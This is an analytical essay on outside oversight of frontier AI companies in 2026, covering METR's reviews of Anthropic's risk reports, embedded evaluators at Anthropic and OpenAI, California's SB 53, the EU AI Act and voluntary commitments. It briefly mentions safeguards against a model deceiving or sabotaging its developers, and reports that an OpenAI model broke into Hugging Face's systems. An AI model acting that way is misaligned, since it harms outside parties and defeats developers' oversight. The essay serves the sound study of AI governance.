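In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are safe enough to use. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February 2026 report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

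The next report shows how an outsider who reads the private version can add to the public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

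The factor of two matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a sign that its models have become "highly capable" if automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

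Anthropic invited this review before it had to. Under its policy, the company must seek an outside review once it concludes that a model is highly capable. If it doubts that a model has crossed that threshold, it can therefore avoid a review that might show the model has, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

Even with inside access, METR couldn't determine precisely how much Anthropic's progress had sped up or how much of the speedup AI had caused. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that judgment very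 uncertain.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Numerical promises are usually easier to check, but this threshold is in the middle of the range of estimates, so both readings are defensible.

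### Evaluators in the office

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

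METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published the following month, showed how much redactions can matter. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, perhaps especially for people who worry about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

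METR was at least free to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

METR's independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that METR's employees are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, although a bank can't remove its supervisors.

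Anthropic's policy addresses part of this objection. It bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, and from being related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. It still allows friendships and shared offices. METR's criticism of the February and August reports is some evidence that it speaks freely, although neither review challenged the conclusion that the risk was low. METR's independence would be tested more if it concluded that Anthropic should stop something profitable.

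### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, receives the unredacted findings.

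Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

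Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The programme so far is narrower than what Altman promised, but it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken the promise.

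OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company ignored its own rules.

Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. This may be the most useful term of their agreement and an easy one for OpenAI to grant. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. If every assessor publishes such a list, outsiders can count refusals and compare companies, even when they can't see what a company refused to show.

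### California enforces what companies write

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover subjects such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. But the law sets no standard for any of them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill.

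Legislators had already weakened the bill to meet objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies must assess the risks of models they use internally, but only a state emergency office sees the summaries of those assessments.

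In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

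OpenAI disputed this in a statement to Fortune, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

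Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. Whoever was right, OpenAI chose the reading that favoured it when the stricter one would have been inconvenient.

### Why such a law can encourage vagueness

A law that enforces whatever a company writes makes clear promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of one day wanting to break a promise. Outsiders could prove the breach 80 percent of the time if the promise is clear, and 10 percent of the time if it is vague. Without the law, a proven breach would cost the company $20 million in lost reputation. With the law, it would cost $50 million, mostly because an official finding is more embarrassing than a watchdog's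 complaint.

| | Expected cost of a clear promise | Expected cost of a vague promise | Extra cost of being clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | $1.6 million | $0.2 million | $1.4 million |
| With the law | $4 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

In this example, the law makes the company less likely to break a clear promise but also less likely to make one. Which effect is stronger depends on what the company gains from being clear. If a customer or insurer insists on precise terms, that gain could outweigh the extra $2.1 million.

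SB 53 provides some protection against this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise. The law also protects employees who report violations. But it doesn't stop a company from starting with a vague framework.

Since California passed SB 53 in September 2025, companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but several have weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. This fits the prediction, but Anthropic attributed the change to its rivals' behaviour and governments' inaction. It also says in its policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If California enforces only those documents, Anthropic had little legal reason to soften its voluntary policy.

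Because of that separation, a company could keep an ambitious policy for the public and a modest one for the Attorney General, and only the modest one would be legally enforceable. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two documents at each company. They could also test whether the law encourages vagueness by comparing how frameworks changed at companies just above and just below the revenue limit, although there may be too few companies in either group for a clear answer.

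### Rules that companies can't rewrite

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes how signatories will meet these duties. The duties also apply to companies that don't sign the code, and a company can't remove them by rewriting its own framework.

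The code requires outside evaluation, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a company is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the drafting of the code's section on reducing technical risks, answered that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

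The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge whether the threat of fines has changed what companies do. Experience with the disinformation code suggests looking at which commitments companies drop as well as what they do.

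Illinois went further than California or the EU on outside checks. Its recently approved law requires third-party evaluations and can penalise evaluators that neglect their duties, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. Such penalties might have helped with TRUSTe, which skipped rechecks it had promised. But CSIS warns that the penalties could also drive away the small independent groups that do much of this work.

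The FTC can act against deceptive statements without an AI-specific law, as it did against TRUSTe. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The investigation doesn't show that either company deceived anyone. If the FTC brings a case, it will have to show that a company's statements misled people, so this kind of enforcement also gives companies a reason to say less.

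The Paris Call relies on its signatories' goodwill. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits. This wording is as easy to satisfy as the Munich accord's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

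### How far the comparison holds

Frontier AI commitments resemble the information codes in several ways that affect compliance. Companies wrote most of the promises themselves and left important words undefined. The main evidence of compliance comes from the companies' own reports, where omissions can favour the company, as they did in Anthropic's survey. Competition also gives each company a reason to do less than it would if its rivals were bound too.

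The tests are much less alike. Indicator could find out how well Instagram labels AI-made images by posting 105 of them. Outsiders need an AI company's permission to test a model it hasn't released or to find out whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and the company can withdraw that permission. In this respect METR and Apollo are more like the auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants chose, than like journalists using a few fake accounts.

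Rare disasters are also harder to learn from than missing labels. Suppose a company's safeguards leave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is still about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰), so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the safeguards were good enough. It would take nearly 300 years without a catastrophe, added up across one or more companies, to give 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 percent. Checkers therefore have to examine whether companies take precautions, and whether those precautions would work, without waiting for outcomes.

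Because there are so few frontier companies, a regulator could afford to place a permanent team in each one, which would be impossible with thousands of chemical plants. But half a dozen companies are too few for an experiment like Gujarat's, or for a statistical comparison of signatories with non-signatories to mean much. There are also few qualified evaluators. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one company shut it out in anger at a report, METR and everyone who relies on its findings would lose a lot.

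The lesson about independent checkers probably transfers best, because evaluators who depend on a company for access have much the same reason to be lenient as auditors who depend on it for fees. Refusing payment does not remove the dependence on access. All the companies could pay into a fund for evaluators, and a regulator could assign the evaluators and fix their access in advance. A second team could then repeat a random part of each assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries, but warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence companies' decisions. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants probably responded to honest audits because the regulator might close them down.

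Evidence from the information codes about precise wording is harder to apply to frontier AI. A platform can promise to label every image that carries a marker, and a tester can count the labels, but a precise AI threshold may measure the wrong thing or become obsolete with the next model. Companies can still make precise promises about procedure, such as how many days evaluators will have with a model before its release, which records they may read, and who must respond to their findings.

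When the disinformation code gained legal force, platforms dropped many of the measures they had signed up to. That lesson applies only partly to companies covered by SB 53. They must have a framework, so they can't leave the scheme in the same way, and any retreat would have to show up in the framework's wording.

### Voluntary promises as drafts of a law

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that many have become law. CSIS compared nine frameworks and bills, including the Seoul commitments, the EU code and six American state bills. Under all nine, developers were expected to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The most demanding state proposals failed, while more moderate ones that resembled existing company practice passed.

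Trying out voluntary commitments before legislating makes it easier to find and fix their flaws. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, in April and July, because the original definitions didn't capture what it was worried about. If legislators had copied an early version into a statute, they might have been stuck with a poor definition for years. Outside reviews are also still being tried out, and METR's early ones have already shown that evaluators need the private version of a report.

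But a law drafted this way may contain only what companies already accept. An earlier version of New York's frontier AI law would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too much risk, but the final version does not. Both New York and California dropped a requirement for independent evaluation from their laws. These provisions were among those that would have restricted companies most.

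The case for binding rules is strongest where safety depends on one company's restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have compelled the restriction and that another company might have released the model. Companies sometimes want binding rules themselves. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law a year earlier but, after its own model broke into Hugging Face's systems, asked the state to extend it to cover monitoring during training. A company that has already decided to pay for a precaution benefits if its rivals must pay for it too.

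Binding rules don't remove the measurement problem. A regulator that had to decide in November 2026 whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed would have faced the same range of estimates as METR. But it could have seen all the evidence without asking permission, and its decision would have stood unless a court overturned it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some proposals try to get several companies to show restraint without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Amodei called for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, which he described as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. His company, Anthropic, would admit them whatever the others did. Anthropic's policy also says that if a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a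 model in the meantime.

A shared evaluator could make stronger conditions workable. In the earlier example, a company with a 70 percent chance of confirming each of three rivals' safeguards could confirm all three only about a third of the time. If an evaluator working inside each company raised that chance to 95 percent, the company could confirm all three about 86 percent of the time (0.95³). The evaluator would only need to report whether each company met the agreed condition, so no company would have to show rivals its methods.

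METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a small precedent, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But METR was assessing risks from AI agents inside the companies, and none of the four had agreed to slow down if another did. Such an agreement would also need a penalty for cheating, as in Han and colleagues' model, and would have to include every company close to the frontier, because a single capable developer that stayed out could release all the others from their promises.
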